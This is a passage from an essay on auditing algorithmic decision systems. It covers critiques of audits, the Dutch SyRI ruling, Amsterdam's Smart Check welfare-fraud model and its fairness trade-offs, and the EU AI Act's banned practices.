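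An early draft, dated February 2023, concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the version published in 2024 makes the narrower claim that their problems cause them to "fail on [their] own terms". In both versions, Wang and colleagues make much the same practical demand, that developers show why a system does not do harm. At present, critics have to prove that it does. The post *AI cannot predict the future*, also by Wang and colleagues, offers 27 questions to put to developers.

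Shifting the burden of proof seems right for systems that can jail people or split up families. The broader claim that the flaws are very hard to fix is less well supported. Optum's joint test with Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the measured bias by changing what the algorithm predicted. Wang and colleagues also chose the eight cases for their consequences, and the evidence for some of the flaws is only partial. They accept that how much justification a system needs depends on its use. Losing the chance of extra nursing care is a different kind of harm from spending months in jail.

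An auditor can measure several of the seven flaws, such as low accuracy, a mismatch between target and goal, or a difference between training data and real applicants. An auditor could ask a developer the 27 questions before testing anything.

### Whether audits lend legitimacy

The AI Now Institute objects to auditing itself, arguing that audits have crowded out firmer rules. A company can absorb a requirement to test and document its products as a cost of doing business, whereas a ban might end the product. The institute points out that technology companies have played a leading part in developing audits, and that the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that binding rules were premature and that it preferred voluntary frameworks. It also quotes two other critics, Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

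Ragnedda and Ruiu describe how this could happen without anyone meaning to deceive. An institution makes a political choice, such as whom to suspect of fraud. Engineers turn the choice into a target, auditors test how accurately the software meets it, and the public hears that the system has passed an audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears its errors, and who can contest a decision.

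*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 blog post, goes further, arguing that an audit report can protect a company in court, reassure its staff and persuade regulators to look elsewhere while the system stays the same. The post misdescribes its main medical example, calling the health-care algorithm a predictor of death and saying its makers responded by removing race, so the argument has to stand without it.

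Some audits do lend legitimacy to the systems they examine, as HireVue's use of its audit for publicity showed. But these critics are making a causal claim, that people would have opposed a system more strongly if nobody had audited it. They offer cases where this seems plausible but don't measure how often it happens. Audits have also had the opposite effect. The AI Now Institute itself says that third-party audits, including *Gender Shades*, were "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy" against AI harms. A company that pays for an audit and controls the press release can use it to gain legitimacy much more easily than one that first learns of the findings from a newspaper.

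### What an audit can add to a judgement of purpose

Someone who thinks a system is wrong in principle may see its error rate as a distraction. In law, though, the error rate can decide the matter. European courts ask whether an interference with people's privacy is proportionate, which means, roughly, that it serves a legitimate aim, that nothing less intrusive would do, and that the benefit is worth the harm. Take 1,000 people who apply for welfare, 30 of them dishonestly:

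- The software catches 24 of the 30 and wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants, or 97 people. About 80% of those flagged are innocent.
- If it wrongly flags only 1% of the honest applicants, or about 10 people, 29% of those flagged are innocent.

A judge or councillor deciding how many innocent households a city may investigate to find 24 cheats would want to know whether the city investigates 97 or 10, even though no formula shows how many are acceptable.

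A Dutch court faced this question in February 2020, when it ruled on SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains, the court found that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. It was one of the first times a court had stopped a digital welfare system on human rights grounds. The court did not need an audit to reach its decision. The state would not disclose how SyRI assessed risk, and the fact that outsiders therefore could not audit the system counted against the state.

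A second reply to the critics is that software should be compared with the people it would replace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. If caseworkers wrongly accuse 97 people in every 1,000 and the software wrongly accuses 60, dropping the software means 37 more false accusations for every 1,000 people. An audit can measure both rates if it also tests the caseworkers. But the comparison assumes that someone has to do the job, and an opponent may think that neither people nor software should.

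Auditors can also include in their standard whether a system is justified. Evani Radiya-Dixit and Gina Neff did this for police face recognition in *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2023). They listed legal and ethical requirements for police in England and Wales, including requirements on privacy, discrimination, human decision-making and oversight, and whether the police had shown that the technology was necessary and proportionate. They applied the list to three uses, all of which failed: live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police, live face recognition by South Wales Police, and a phone app that South Wales officers used to identify people.

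This answers the objection that audits must take a system's purpose for granted. Many of the requirements came from existing law, so a court could check whether the researchers had applied those correctly. It is harder to say who should choose the ethical requirements that go beyond the law. An auditor who opposes a technology could choose requirements that no system would meet, and a company could choose requirements that every system would meet.

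### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to make its welfare AI, Smart Check, fair. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because a national risk-profiling system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents who received child-care benefits. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the Smart Check project from its start in 2019.

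When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for anything suspicious and can pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted software to take over the caseworker's first check so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more real errors. It hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

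The city's data scientists trained a model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. People could also read how the model worked. Its target was less satisfactory, because it predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. The label could include an honest mistake, so it did not stand for fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that over half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally saw.

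The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, had the city run further tests, and showed how the results depended on the definition of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
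| Share of all applicants who were flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks harder on Dutch applicants in the second row and harder on non-Dutch applicants in the other three. When two groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on all of these measures. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, and on that measure non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. An honest applicant might have preferred the last measure, the chance of being flagged despite having done nothing wrong, where the gap was 70%.

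Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the data scientists reweighted the past cases used in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap on the second measure in the table grew, and so did the existing disadvantage of full-time parents compared with other people.

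The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often. The adjusted model looked fairer than the caseworkers and was 20% more accurate in internal tests. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own data-protection bodies approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had persuaded the city to drop some variables, but wrote in March 2022 that the experiment should stop. It argued that running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

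The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 and put nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project, which had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

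These tests established that the model, as built, did not do what the city wanted it for, but they established less about bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. The 95% interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from about 0.92 to 1.61, so the difference could be chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said only that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Groot Wassink spoke of "enormous bias", which is more than a pilot of this size could establish. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

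Some of the poor performance may have been easy to fix. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the score for flagging people too low, an unsurprising mistake given that half the cases in the model's training data deserved investigation. De Koning wanted another 12 months of work. No test could show whether that was worth the money or the risk to the people the next pilot would flag. The city also chose the measure of fairness and decided that nationality mattered more than parenthood, and tests could not settle those questions either. Its elected council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

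Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

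Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, answered Chen by saying that the council had always said the existing process discriminated too. Its members wanted higher benefits, less paperwork and less suspicion, and a fairer way of choosing whom to suspect gave them none of these. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was "fundamentally a bad idea" however well it performed. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

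Amsterdam never had to answer the objections of de Zwart and the council, because the model failed its pilot. If the model had flagged fewer people, found more errors and treated every group alike, their objections would have been just as strong, but the city would have found them much harder to accept.

The project's public record also shows that a favourable test result can stay published after it no longer holds. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and is better than staff at finding applications to investigate.

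### Practices the European Union bans

A legislature can ban a practice, so that auditors and city officials no longer have to decide whether its purpose is acceptable. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, banned eight practices. The bans took effect in February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Practice | What the ban covers |
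|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scores based on behaviour or personal traits that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Inferring emotions | Use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Building face-recognition databases | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or security cameras |
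| Live face recognition by police in public places | All uses except a few, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack |

Under such a rule, a low error rate is no defence. An employer whose software reads workers' emotions equally well for men and women is still breaking the law. The AI Now Institute prefers firm rules of this kind, which spare the people affected from having to prove harm one product at a time.

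The bans are less clear in borderline cases. A court deciding whether a social score leads to "disproportionate" treatment has to make the same kind of judgement as the court in the SyRI case. A police force can say that it does not rely "solely" on profiling because its predictions rest partly on facts about a suspect's conduct. An auditor would then have to find out what data the system uses and how officers use the results. The ban on emotion recognition is also narrower than the case against the technology would support. It covers offices but not borders, yet if software cannot reliably read emotions from faces, as scholars cited by Raji and colleagues maintain, it will be no more reliable at a border than in an office.

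Smart Check would probably have fallen outside Article 5. The Act classes software for deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk. Public bodies may use such software if they meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight and assess its effect on people's rights. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, the EU has postponed these requirements, and the Act encourages public bodies to involve the people affected only "where appropriate". Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council three times and was not persuaded, and the Act would allow it to do the same again. Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, says it has no plans to use AI on applicants again.
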